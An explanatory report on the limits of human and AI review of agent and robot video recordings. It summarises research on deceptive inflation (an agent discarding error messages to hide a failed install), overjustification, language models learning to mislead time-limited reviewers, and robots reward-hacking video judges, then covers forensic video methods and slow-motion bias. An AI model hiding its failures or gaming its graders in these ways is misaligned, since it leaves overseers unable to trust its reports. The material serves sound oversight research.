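In the first example, the agent installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, which may fail to install. It can add a short command that discards error messages. The command doesn't change the log of a successful installation, but it removes all trace of a failed one. A reviewer who finds nothing about CUDA in the log doesn't know whether the agent skipped it or hid a failure. If she thinks hiding is unlikely, she rates this log above one that shows an error, and the agent learns to discard its errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

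In the second example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a package that installs silently when all goes well. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that NumPy is there but produces pages of text the reviewer would rather not read. If she suspects that the lack of output means the agent skipped the installation, the agent learns to switch on the logging, which is called overjustification. An agent reviewed on video might also be overjustifying if it held every window open for five seconds so that reviewers could read it.

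They also trained simulated agents while varying the reviewer's beliefs and the cost of each trick. In the CUDA example, the agents changed their behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. In the NumPy example, their behaviour matched the theory in all but four settings.

### Assumptions and remedies

The theory assumes a reviewer who holds coherent probabilities and averages over them correctly. Real reviewers don't, but Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect results in practice to be at least as bad. They also assume that the agent sees everything and cannot influence the reviewer just by telling her things. The theorem compares perfectly trained policies, which real training only approximates.

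The reviewer in the theory also doesn't know which policy produced a recording. If she knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, her estimates would be right on average even if she saw nothing, because she would know how often the agent hides errors and would mark it down accordingly.

The theorem also assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. This fits brief features poorly, because a reviewer may notice a 33-millisecond window on one viewing and miss it on the next. The estimated return can still be averaged over what she might see, as in the numerical example below.

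The first remedy they consider is to correct for the reviewer's beliefs. If the developer knows what she believed when she made each choice, an algorithm can infer from her choices the returns she really cares about. They tried this in four settings where standard RLHF failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because her choices fitted more than one set of values. This can happen in the CUDA example, where a successful installation looks the same with and without the trick, so her choices can't reveal how much she minds the trick itself. Where her choices do identify her values, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result.

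For video, this remedy would require knowing what a reviewer saw in each clip, which she often can't report herself. The other suggestions depend less on knowing what she saw. A developer could combine many cheap judgements with a few expensive ones from reviewers who see everything. The reviewer could also question the model about what happened, although nobody has a reliable way to ensure honest answers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) also describes the hope, known as weak-to-strong generalisation, that a capable model trained on flawed judgements might still learn the goal behind them.

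### A fault that lasts one frame

Suppose policy A does its task without faults and scores 0.90. Policy B works faster and appears to score 0.97, but each of its recordings contains a one-frame fault, such as the agent accepting a permission window, that should lower the score by 0.5. B's true score is 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47.

If reviewers see the fault in a share p of recordings, B's average score is

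0.97 − 0.5 × p.

At p = 10%, B scores 0.92 and reviewers prefer it to A. Training that moves a model from A to B raises the average score by 0.02 but lowers the true value by 0.43. Overestimation error rises from 0 to 0.45, so the change is deceptive inflation.

The preference reverses when p exceeds 0.07 / 0.5 = 14%. In general, the share of faults reviewers catch must exceed the apparent advantage divided by the penalty for the fault. Reviewers can therefore miss most of the serious faults and still steer training the right way. Minor faults are harder to deter. If the penalty were only 0.1, B would still be worse than A, at 0.87, but reviewers would have to catch more than 70% of the faults to prefer A.

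The 14% threshold applies when reviewers give scores and the developer averages them. When reviewers compare clips instead, the threshold can be much higher, because a comparison records which clip won but not by how much. One that exposes a serious fault counts no more than one that B wins narrowly. A perfectly consistent reviewer who compares one clip of each policy picks B whenever she doesn't see the fault, however slight B's advantage. At p = 10%, B wins nine comparisons out of ten, and it wins most of them until p reaches 50%. For less consistent reviewers, the threshold is between 14% and 50%. With β = 10 in the formula above, it is about 26%.

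General suspicion doesn't solve the problem. If the reviewer assumes that some clean-looking recordings hide a fault and marks them all down, she also marks down A, whose recordings look just as clean. A would then have an incentive to show that it isn't hiding a fault, even if doing so made its work worse, which is how overjustification begins.

### Reviewers short of time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on judgements that miss things makes human reviewers worse at judging its output, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The tasks involved text and code, and the reviewers were limited by time.

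In the first task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Wen and colleagues trained one version of the model with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. In the second task, a model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own tests if they wished. No large set of human judgements existed for this task, so training rewarded programs that passed the two simplest available tests, which were much like the few simple tests that reviewers tended to write.

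The table compares reviewers' judgements before and after RLHF. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
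| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, reviewers approved more of the models' answers, although the answers were hardly more often correct. Reviewers also caught a smaller share of the wrong outputs. In programming, that share fell from 70% to 52%. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so less effort doesn't explain the drop. Those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones could still pass every test a reviewer wrote.

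If the same happens with video, the share of faults that reviewers catch will change during training, whereas in the two-policy example it stays fixed. Among faults that bring the same advantage, training would favour those that reviewers see least often, so a model that left a window up for ten frames might learn to leave it up for only one.

The size of these effects is in dispute. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions had no determinable answer. The reward models never received the passage, so they could only reward the model for sounding right, and the model could hardly learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and a few other changes,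 and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two versions. They also found that training had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, but their paper doesn't mention this.

The figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The disputed set-up is also a fairly clear example of a judge lacking the evidence, like a reviewer who cannot see a brief event. But when Chandna and colleagues took the passages away again and kept the newer model, it learned little and did not exploit the reward model either, so missing evidence alone was not enough to produce the failure.

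### Rewards from video

Since then, most experiments with video have used an AI model as the judge. They show how a judge's blind spots affect the trained model, but people don't always share those blind spots. *RoboReward* (2026) found that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that never opened the drawer it was meant to, and two out of five to one that did. A person would easily catch either mistake.

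In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot trained on such a judge earned more and more reward without ever completing its task, a failure known as reward hacking. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared perceived with true success across 40 robot tasks and found that reward hacking was the main way GPT-5 and Gemini failed as judges. One of the models' mistakes was to interpret a blocked view of an object as the robot lifting it, similar to the mistake reviewers made in 2017.

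Schroeder and colleagues' own judge failed differently. In a hand review of failed attempts, 34% of its errors came from missing brief events or small changes, such as a first contact or the release of a latch. Robots rarely exploited these misses. Instead, the judge overlooked things the robots did right, so they earned too little reward to learn from them.

*CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) trained a video generator with a reward model that scores videos in the generator's internal format, before they are converted to viewable frames. When training also tied the generator to real footage, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74 over 1,000 steps, while a measure of motion fell from 68 to 28 and image quality fell from 68 to 64. Without that restraint, the videos began to blur around step 15 and had collapsed by step 100. Continually retraining the reward model on the generator's latest output,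 together with further restraints on the generator, prevented the collapse.

Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, report that human comparisons between pairs of generated videos contain a lot of labelling noise, and *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) explains that annotators often disagree about which video in a pair they prefer. Reward models trained on such labels tend to learn superficial shortcuts. Neither paper measures how much of the disagreement arises because one annotator saw a defect that the other missed.

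### Does training have to find the gap?

A sceptic might reply that a missed feature does harm only if the agent can learn to exploit it during training. If a light flashes for one frame in the background and the agent's actions don't affect it, reviewers will miss it equally often in every clip, so missing it won't change which clips they prefer.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of this reply in *CriticHack*, because they predicted where training would exploit a reward model. Robots learned to open a particular drawer or stack a particular cube. The reward model, Robometer, often gave high scores to a robot that performed the right action on the wrong object. Luo and colleagues predicted that an outcome would become more common if its average score was higher than that of the outcomes it could replace.

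On the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer scored 0.61 on average, slightly less than the 0.64 for opening the right one. Both scores were well above the average of 0.32 for all attempts, most of which failed outright, so training increased successes by 10 percentage points and wrong-drawer openings by 11. A developer who watched only the success rate would have missed the increase in wrong-drawer openings. Training on the simulator's record of success instead raised successes by 14 points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged. On a physical robot, wrong-drawer openings rose from 8% to 24% after Robometer training.

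On the stacking task, Luo and colleagues tried three arrangements of the cubes and predicted trouble in one. In that arrangement, training raised the share of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the share fell from 18% to zero. The sceptic is therefore partly right, because whether the same flawed reward model did harm depended on how the cubes were arranged.

A fault can also spread when reviewers score it only slightly higher than the alternative. In the standard mathematical account of RLHF with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, training multiplies each behaviour's share by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to 100%, with a smaller λ meaning a weaker penalty. Suppose a model initially follows policies A and B half the time each, and reviewers score them at 0.90 and 0.92. With λ = 0.1, B's share rises only to 55%. With λ = 0.01, it rises to 88%, and the average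 true value falls from 0.69 to 0.52.

Training by trial and error can only strengthen behaviour that occurs at least once. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs had 5,040 attempts, so a behaviour that starts out in 1 attempt in 10,000 would have about a 40% chance of appearing. A larger run would raise that chance. When a shortcut is easy to find, models learn it reliably. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three models were trained on outcomes alone in a search task, their use of a forbidden source of answers rose from under 1% to over 99%.

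A model that has beliefs about its judge may also not need to discover a gap by chance. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model from early and late in reinforcement learning, and gave each version different beliefs about what its grader rewards. The early version broke an explicit promise 40% of the time under one belief and 24% under the other. The difference was much larger for the late version, which broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewards honesty. The experiment didn't involve perception, but a model that adjusts its behaviour to its grader in this way might also use general knowledge of what people fail to see in video.

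Judgements that miss things can cause harm even when the model does not exploit them. A fault that brings no advantage can persist because training hardly discourages it. If policy C is identical to A except for a fault that lowers its score by 0.5 when reviewers see it, and they see it 10% of the time, its average score is only 0.05 lower. Schroeder and colleagues' robots failed to learn because their judge missed brief successes. Similarly, if a reviewer wrongly rejects a monitor's report of a permission window, training on that rejection makes the monitor less likely to report the next one.

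## How do forensic examiners inspect video?

A reviewer who doubts the monitor's report can pause the recording and step through it to frame 137. Forensic video examiners do similar work for courts, but they don't assume a paused picture is accurate. The player may have skipped a frame or given one the wrong time, and part of the picture may be copied from an earlier frame.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include federal, state and local law-enforcement agencies in the United States, describes the general workflow for examiners in *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis*. The steps below come from version 1.1, published in March 2024. SWGDE's *Current Documents* now lists a version 2.0 from 2025.

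### The workflow

1. The analyst obtains the native file, in the format that the recording device produced. If only a converted copy exists, she tells the person who requested the work what it may lack, such as the original frame timing.
2. She makes a working copy and computes a hash of both files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. If the two hashes match, the copy is exact.
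3. She reads the file's properties, such as its frame rate and resolution, with several tools and writes down any disagreement between them.
4. She examines the copy and corrects faults in a set order. Faults in the file format come first, such as a stretched picture, then faults of the camera, such as poor focus. Noise or blur in the area of interest comes last.
5. She records every processing step and setting, so that a similarly trained analyst could repeat the work and reach a comparable conclusion.
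6. She answers the question, or reports "inconclusive" if the footage can't settle it. A numerical answer may need a margin of error.
7. A comparably trained analyst independently reviews the result, and the organisation has a procedure for disagreements.

Some recorders save video in a format that ordinary software can't open. For these recordings, SWGDE prefers to change only the container, the outer file format that holds the pictures and sound. The next choice is a conversion that discards nothing from the pictures. The last resort is to capture the screen while the manufacturer's player runs.

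The workflow sets out what practitioners agree on but gives no error rates for analysts who follow it, so the case for each step is the mistake it prevents. Suppose a company's review platform converts every recording to 15 frames per second to save bandwidth. Half the frames disappear, and frame 137 has an even chance of being among them. The reviewer could step through every frame she has and honestly report that no permission window appeared. Comparing the hash of her file with the hash of the monitor's file would show that they differ.

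### Why pressing "next frame" is not enough

The "next frame" button moves the player to the next picture it can display, but doesn't show how much time has passed between the two pictures. Some security systems record 5 frames per second while nothing moves and 15 when something does. Others don't keep to the rate their owner chose. SWGDE's *Considerations for the Use of Time-Based Analysis of Digital Video for Court* gives the example of a system set to 10 frames per second that records 4 images in one second, 10 in the next and 12 in the one after.

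Suppose a car's brake lights come on four frames before it hits another car. At the nominal 10 frames per second, that is 0.4 seconds before the impact, but if the system was recording only 4 frames per second at the time, it is one second. A car travelling at a steady 50 kilometres per hour covers about 6 metres in 0.4 seconds and 14 metres in one second. At 4 frames per second, there are also 250 milliseconds between pictures, so an event that lasts 200 milliseconds can fall entirely between two of them, and an examiner stepping through the file would not see it.

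Frames can also disappear after the recording, when someone converts, transfers or screen-captures the file. Conversion can also add frames, for example by showing each frame three times to turn 10 frames per second into 30. A reviewer who steps through the result sees three identical pictures in a row and may conclude that nothing moved for a tenth of a second, although the camera took no new picture in that time.

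According to SWGDE, the same file can run at different speeds in two video players, and even the manufacturer's player may play it at the wrong speed.

Examiners therefore look up the time that the file gives for each frame. Files in the MP4 family store a whole number for each frame, and a timescale, which is the number of units in a second:

presentation time = stored number ÷ timescale.

In a 30-frame-per-second recording with a timescale of 600 units per second, frame 137 might have the timestamp 2,720 and frame 138 the timestamp 2,740. Dividing by 600 gives 4.533 and 4.567 seconds, so frame 137 lasts 33 milliseconds. SWGDE's *Best Practice for Frame Timing Analysis of Video* (2022) explains how to list these times with ffprobe, a free program. The first frame's time isn't always zero, so a monitor and a reviewer can give different times for the same frame unless both measure from the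 first frame.

The recorder's software may have calculated the stored times incorrectly. In SWGDE's worked example, which also concerns a car's brake lights, the examiner subtracts the time of the frame where the lights come on from the time of the frame showing the impact. Before reporting the result, she returns to the scene, uses the same system to record a timer made of small lights, and checks that the times in the new file agree with the timer. The test should put at least as much load on the recorder as the original event did. If 16 cameras were filming a busy shop, all 16 should be filming during the test.

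A company could check its screen recorder in the same way. It could display a counter that goes up by one each time a 60-hertz screen redraws, and record it at 30 frames per second while the agent is busy. The counter should rise by two between recorded frames, so a jump of four would mean the recorder had dropped a frame.

### Full frames and predicted frames

Even a correctly timed frame may contain little that the camera recorded at that moment. Most video files use inter-frame compression, which stores most frames as predicted changes from other frames instead of as full pictures. SWGDE's *Technical Overview of Digital Video Files* (2026) describes three types:

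- An I-frame is a full picture that takes nothing from other frames.
- A P-frame contains changes from an earlier frame.
- A B-frame can draw on frames both before and after it, and usually contains the least new information.

The software that compresses a video, called the encoder, divides each picture into macroblocks, often 16 by 16 pixels. In a predicted frame (P-frame), it can copy or move a block from another frame or store a new one. It stores new information only if the change exceeds a threshold, so SWGDE warns that small changes in a single frame can be missed.

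Suppose the permission window recording has a full frame every 30 frames (1, 31, 61, 91, 121 and so on), so frame 137 is a predicted frame. The window looks very different from the desktop behind it, so the encoder should store the window's blocks afresh and copy most of the rest. A fainter change is less likely to be stored. If the agent ticks a pale grey box for one frame, the change may stay below the threshold, in which case the frame will show an empty box. An empty box in a predicted frame is therefore weak evidence that the agent never ticked it.

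This loss occurs when the encoder makes the file, so it affects both a reviewer and a model that use the same file. It creates a perceptual gap when they use different versions. A monitor that reads the screen live, before compression, may detect a tick that the saved recording doesn't contain. The reviewer would then reject a correct report even after carefully inspecting the right frame.

Copying can also prolong an error. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of H.264 Coded Video for Examiners*, which covers one widely used format, explains that certain full frames reset the process, so no later frame depends on anything before the reset. At 30 frames per second, a block that the encoder copied wrongly could persist for up to a second if resets come every 30 frames, or up to ten seconds if they come every 300.

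B-frames also complicate the order of frames, because software may have to decode a later frame before it can reconstruct an earlier one. In one SWGDE example, a frame decoded at 0.200 seconds appears at 0.300, after a frame decoded at 0.234. A tool that listed frames in decoding order would reverse these two, and could make an agent seem to click a button before the button appeared.

### Differencing, averaging and macroblock analysis

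Frame differencing subtracts each frame from the one before it. For a pixel with brightness I, the difference is

D = |I(this frame) − I(previous frame)|.

Where nothing changes, D is zero and the result is black. Suppose the permission window measures 400 by 200 pixels and has a brightness of 100, against 40 for the desktop. The window appears as a grey rectangle of brightness 60 in the difference between frames 136 and 137, when it opens, and again in the difference between 137 and 138, when it closes. Two matching rectangles in a row indicate an event that lasted one frame.

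An examiner can also average D over the screen to get one number for each difference picture. In a full-HD recording, the window covers about 4% of the pixels and raises the average by 2.3. A moving mouse pointer might change 2,000 pixels by 100 levels each, which raises the average by only 0.1. On a chart of the whole recording, the window's spike would be more than 20 times as high as the pointer's. However, scrolling a page or playing a film on the desktop would produce larger spikes, and a box that fades in over several seconds would produce almost no spike.

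SWGDE also lists differencing as a way to tell new pixels from copied ones. In camera footage, sensor noise should make two fresh pictures of the same wall differ slightly, so a difference of exactly zero suggests that the encoder copied the block. A screen recording has no sensor noise, so a difference of zero may mean only that nothing on the screen changed.

Frame averaging has the opposite purpose. It combines many frames of a still scene to bring out faint details, such as a number plate in grainy footage. As with pixels, averaging ten frames reduces independent noise by a factor of about three. But averaging also hides brief features. If only one of the ten frames shows the permission window, the average is (9 × 40 + 100) / 10 = 46, so the window appears faintly and a reviewer could easily overlook it.

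Compression can make averaging frames useless, even for faint features. If an encoder copies a patch of wall unchanged through 30 frames, the average has the same noise in that patch as the first frame. An examiner unaware of the copying might mistake one look at the wall for 30 independent ones.

Macroblock analysis detects this by showing which blocks of a frame the encoder stored as new and which it copied from other frames. If the blocks that make up the permission window are new in frame 137, the recorder stored the window at that moment, and the examiner can rule out a leftover from another frame. If the blocks around an unticked box are copies from frame 121, that part of frame 137 mostly repeats the picture from half a second earlier. The copied box still has some value as evidence, because the encoder presumably found no large change there.

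The three methods help an examiner decide where to look and how much to trust the picture she finds, but someone still has to work out what an event means, for example by recognising it as a permission request.

### AI-enhanced footage

Examiners can also have an AI model sharpen a video to make it easier to inspect. In March 2024, a court in King County, Washington, excluded a video that an AI tool had enhanced. Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* calls the ruling an apparent first. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting outside a bar, and said he had fired in self-defence. A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on a phone. The defence argued that the original had low resolution and a lot of motion blur, and offered a version that its expert had processed with Topaz Video AI.

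The expert was a filmmaker with no forensic training. According to Resch's *When AI Invents the Pixels*, the filmmaker testified that the tool added sharpness and smoother edges, but he didn't know what videos its developer had trained it on and couldn't explain how its algorithm worked. The prosecution's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, testified that the enhanced frames had about 16 times as many pixels as the originals. He said the tool had removed information from the original images and added information that was not in them.

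Forensic analysts routinely enlarge pictures. Enlarging one fourfold in each direction creates 15 new pixels for every original one, whatever the method. The simplest method they accept, nearest neighbour, repeats existing pixels, and others blend neighbouring pixels by a fixed formula, so anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same picture. The objection to AI enhancers is that they fill in what similar images usually contain, not that they add pixels. A blurred object in a hand may become a sharp object of the wrong kind. Resch adds that the same tool can give different results on the same video.

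According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, the prosecution's expert said the enhancement also made it impossible to tell which of the original frames were full and which were predicted. An examiner with only the enhanced file could not have done a macroblock analysis of the phone's recording.

The two sides also disagreed about which experts had to accept the tool. The court applied a rule that a new scientific technique needs general acceptance among the relevant experts. Many video producers use AI enhancement, but the court decided that the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, who had neither reviewed nor accepted the tool. The court wrote that the enhanced video "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The trial went ahead with the original footage, and the jury convicted Puloka in May 2024.

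Resch, writing for defence lawyers, found no published American decision in favour of such footage as of about the end of 2025. However, the trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and the case for the tool was weak because the defence presented no validation tests and no research on its reliability in forensic work. A tool with known error rates on similar footage might do better. But Resch cites a proof, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, that the more realistic a restored image looks, the greater the unavoidable uncertainty about the true scene.

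Reviewers of AI systems could run into the same problem when they zoom in on small text. If the words in a permission window are only 5 pixels tall, an AI enhancer might draw either "Share contacts" or "Share content" equally clearly. The reviewer would be comparing one model's report with another model's prediction. She could still use the enhanced image as a lead if she confirms the words on the original frame or records that they are illegible. Resch advises lawyers to ask whether an expert tried several settings and why he chose the version he presented. The same questions apply to a reviewer who tries three enhancements and keeps the one that agrees with the monitor.

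### What the examiner knows in advance

An examiner who has heard that the suspect confessed may see a gun where she would otherwise have seen a dark shape. Version 1.1 of SWGDE's workflow has only one sentence on this, a note to take care with information that could bias the analyst, and doesn't explain how to do so.

The usual proposal is to limit case information to what the task requires. An analyst measuring the time between brake lights and impact needs to know which camera made the recording, but not whether the driver had been drinking. Sequential unmasking also controls the order in which she learns things. She examines the footage and writes down her findings, then receives the next piece of information and records whether it changes her mind. Anyone who reads the file later can see which conclusions came from the video alone.

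There is good reason to worry about this bias. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the examiners themselves had earlier judged to match, but told them the prints came from a famous case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their answers. However, the experiment was tiny and used still images, and it tested the harm done by misleading information, not whether withholding information makes examiners more accurate.

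The closest evidence from AI review is the advertising experiment by Agarwaal and colleagues, in which reviewers marked the product as wrong far more often when they could see the AI judges' findings. The right answers for those ads weren't known, so the experiment can't show whether hiding the findings made reviewers more accurate.

A reviewer who is told nothing about the monitor's report will probably miss an event as brief as the permission window, so her first answer will be "nothing happened" whether or not the monitor is right. A compromise would be to tell her to inspect frames 130 to 145 without telling her what the monitor found there. If she then describes a permission window in her own words, her description supports the report more strongly than a click on "agree" would.

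The same care should apply to the second analyst. SWGDE recommends an independent review but doesn't say the reviewer should examine the footage before reading the first analyst's conclusion. If she reads the conclusion first, the two analysts may agree for the same bad reason.

### The cost of stepping through every frame

An hour of video at 30 frames per second has 108,000 frames, so looking at each for one second takes 30 hours, nearly four eight-hour days. In general,

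review time = recorded time × frame rate × seconds per frame.

| Recording | Frames | Time at one second per frame |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds at 30 frames per second | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 minute at 30 frames per second | 1,800 | 30 minutes |
| 1 hour at 5 frames per second | 18,000 | 5 hours |
| 1 hour at 30 frames per second | 108,000 | 30 hours |
| 1,000 hours at 30 frames per second | 108 million | 30,000 hours |

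A company whose agents produced 1,000 hours of recordings a day would need 3,750 people working eight hours each to step through every frame, and twice as many if a second person checked every result. These figures allow one second per frame, which is a short time to read a crowded screen. At five seconds per frame, an hour-long recording would take 150 hours to review.

A reviewer who did all that work could still miss the window. Only one frame in 108,000 is bad, and people miss rare targets more often than common ones and become less alert during long sessions. No experiment described here has measured how many single-frame events people find when they step through an hour of video, so it would be a mistake to assume that frame-stepping catches them all.

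Skipping unchanged frames helps a lot with screen recordings, which may stay still for long periods while an agent waits or a person would be reading. If 95% of the frames were identical to the one before, the reviewer would have 5,400 left to inspect, which would take an hour and a half at one second each. How much time this saves depends on what the software counts as identical. An exact comparison keeps every frame that differs in the file, even if only a cursor blinked, while a looser one saves more time but may miss a faint change. The encoder may already have removed some faint changes when it compressed the recording.

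Forensic examiners avoid most of this work because they rarely need to search a whole recording. The request usually identifies the relevant event, so they can spend an hour on the few seconds around it. If a monitor's report includes an accurate timestamp, a reviewer can also go straight to the event. Stepping through the second before it and the second after takes about a minute.

### Using forensic methods to review AI

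In AI review, a close counterpart to the native file is the input that reached the model. A matching hash proves that the reviewer and the model started from the same recording, but many models receive only a small sample of shrunken frames. If a monitor received ten of the 300 frames, the developer should save those ten at the size the monitor received them, with the time of each. The reviewer can then check both whether the window was in the recording and whether the monitor received a frame showing it. If frame 137 is missing from the ten, a correct report of the window was a lucky guess or came from other evidence.

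To make an AI system's analysis repeatable, the developer has to record the model version, the question and the sampling settings along with the steps. Even then, a model may answer differently the second time, so the record must also include the original answer. Resch warns lawyers in *Digital Parallel Construction* that the most dangerous AI evidence can be a processing step rather than the video the jury sees. Shrinking and sampling a recording before a model analyzes it is one such step, and reviewers seldom see the result.

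"Inconclusive" would also be a useful answer for people who compare clips to train a model. When a reviewer notices a flicker but has to choose a winner, her choice enters the training data as an ordinary preference. If she could answer "can't tell", the developer could send the pair to someone with more time. Discarding such pairs would be a mistake, because it would disproportionately remove clips with brief faults. The option doesn't help with faults that reviewers don't notice, since someone who saw an ordinary desktop has no reason to feel unsure.

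Other parts of forensic practice are harder to apply to AI. Most AI recordings will never get an hour of an expert's time, so a company has to choose which ones to examine that closely. Examiners also usually start with a known question, such as how long before the impact the driver braked. An auditor checking whether an agent misbehaved has no single moment to examine and may not recognise the problem when it appears.

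In court, the opposing side also has a reason to attack the analysis. In the Puloka case, the prosecution got the filmmaker to admit under questioning what he didn't know about his own tool, and hired an expert to examine his work. A reviewer who approves an agent's recording normally faces no such opponent. A company could pay a second examiner to find errors in a sample of approvals, with access to the same files and settings the reviewer had.

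## Does slow motion lead to better judgements?

Stepping through single frames takes too long for most review work, so a reviewer might play the recording at quarter speed instead. Ten seconds of footage then take only 40 seconds to watch, and the permission window stays on screen for 133 milliseconds rather than 33. That should be long enough to recognise it as a window, though perhaps not to read the request.

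Slow motion can help a reviewer establish what happened, such as which button the agent clicked. But she may also have to interpret what happened, judging whether the agent was careless, a robot used too much force, or an action was deliberate. Slow playback can change those judgements without making them more accurate. The evidence comes mainly from crime footage and sport, where people judge other people.

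### What happened

Referees make some factual decisions better in slow motion. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier experiment with staged football scenes. Slow motion helped referees decide whether there had been a foul, especially at corner kicks, where several pairs of players may be pushing each other at once. It didn't help them choose the right card. *Slow motion bias* (Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger, 2023) reports that people also spotted basketball fouls more often at half speed than at normal speed. Quarter speed brought no clear further gain.

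Slow motion adds no information to the file. At quarter speed, a 30-frame-per-second recording shows only 7.5 different frames a second, and any error in the frame timing becomes four times as long. Some software makes slow motion look smoother by generating frames in between, but those frames are guesses about what the camera would have recorded.

### A shooting at two speeds

A jury convicted John Lewis of fatally shooting a police officer in a Philadelphia doughnut shop in 2007. His lawyer argued on appeal that repeated slow-motion replays had made a reflex look intentional. The appeal court rejected the argument, but research gives it some support, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016).

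*Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (Caruso, Burns and Converse, 2016) describes four experiments in which 1,610 people watched either surveillance footage of a real robbery that ended in a murder or replays of violent contact in American football. People who saw the action in slow motion judged it more intentional than people who saw it at normal speed.

Caruso and colleagues then used the answers about the shooting to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people for each speed. All 12 jurors thought the gunman had intended to kill in 39 of the normal-speed juries and 150 of the slow-motion juries. The simulation did not include deliberation, so it covers only the opinions jurors would bring into the jury room.

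Requiring 12 people to agree makes the difference look larger than it was for each viewer. If a share p of viewers see an intent to kill, the chance that 12 random viewers all see it is p¹². A result of 39 in 1,000 corresponds to a p of about 76%, and 150 in 1,000 to about 85%. For a company where one reviewer decides alone, the effect would therefore be roughly 9 percentage points, not a fourfold increase.

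Caruso and colleagues reduced the effect, but did not remove it, by adding a clock to the video that showed how much time had really passed. They got the same result in four further experiments with 2,737 people, in which viewers saw the action at both speeds.

None of these experiments can establish which viewers were right, because nobody has an independent measure of what the gunman intended. Normal speed might make people underestimate intent. The experiments do show that the same evidence can lead to different verdicts depending on playback speed.

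### Why slowed actions look deliberate

Caruso and colleagues attribute the effect to slow motion making viewers feel that the person had more time to act, and therefore more time to think. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64* reports that, on a scale from 0 (almost no time to assess the situation) to 100 (quite a lot), viewers of the shooting gave an average rating of 55 at normal speed and 69 in slow motion. Even viewers who knew the true elapsed time felt that the gunman had more time when they watched in slow motion.

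Hüttner and colleagues tested this explanation by showing 102 people four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed. One group saw each clip labelled with its speed. Ratings of intent rose at quarter speed but not clearly at half speed. The label lowered ratings at every speed, but the increase from normal to quarter speed was just as large with the label as without it.

People who felt that the player had plenty of time also tended to rate the foul as more intentional. But their estimates of how many seconds it lasted had no clear relation to their ratings of intent. A viewer may therefore know that a foul took half a second and still feel that the player had time to plan it. Alternatively, people may have given similar answers about time and intent because they answered the two questions together.

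A clock is still useful for factual questions. Hüttner and colleagues report that in their earlier, larger study, viewers who knew how much a clip had been slowed no longer overestimated how long the action had taken. In the new study, the label seemed to help in the same way, but the result was not statistically reliable.

A study of advertising provides independent evidence that slow motion makes actions look more intentional. In *The Effect of Slow Motion Video on Consumer Inference* (Yin, Jia and Zheng, 2021), 313 people watched an advert in which someone eats instant noodles. Viewers rated the eating as slightly more intentional in slow motion (7.49 out of 9) than at normal speed (7.06). The slow-motion version also made them willing to pay less for the noodles, apparently because the enjoyment seemed less spontaneous.

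### Referees disagree with each other, and so do the studies

Spitz and colleagues tested 88 elite referees from five European countries on 60 tackles from international matches. Each referee saw half the tackles at normal speed and half at quarter speed, and chose no card, a yellow card or a red card for each. Two former international referees had already decided the correct answers, with help from a senior official where they disagreed.

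The referees matched those decisions 61% of the time at normal speed and 63% in slow motion, which is not a reliable difference. But they punished players more harshly in slow motion. Spitz and colleagues' statistical model makes it possible to calculate the effect for a typical referee and tackle:

| Panel's decision | Chance of a red card at normal speed | Chance of a red card in slow motion |
|---|---|---|
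| Yellow card | 6% | 13% |
| Red card | 41% | 63% |

The extra severity therefore made some judgements of tackles wrong and corrected others, which helps explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. The panel could use both speeds and may itself have relied on slow motion, so its decisions are not a neutral standard.

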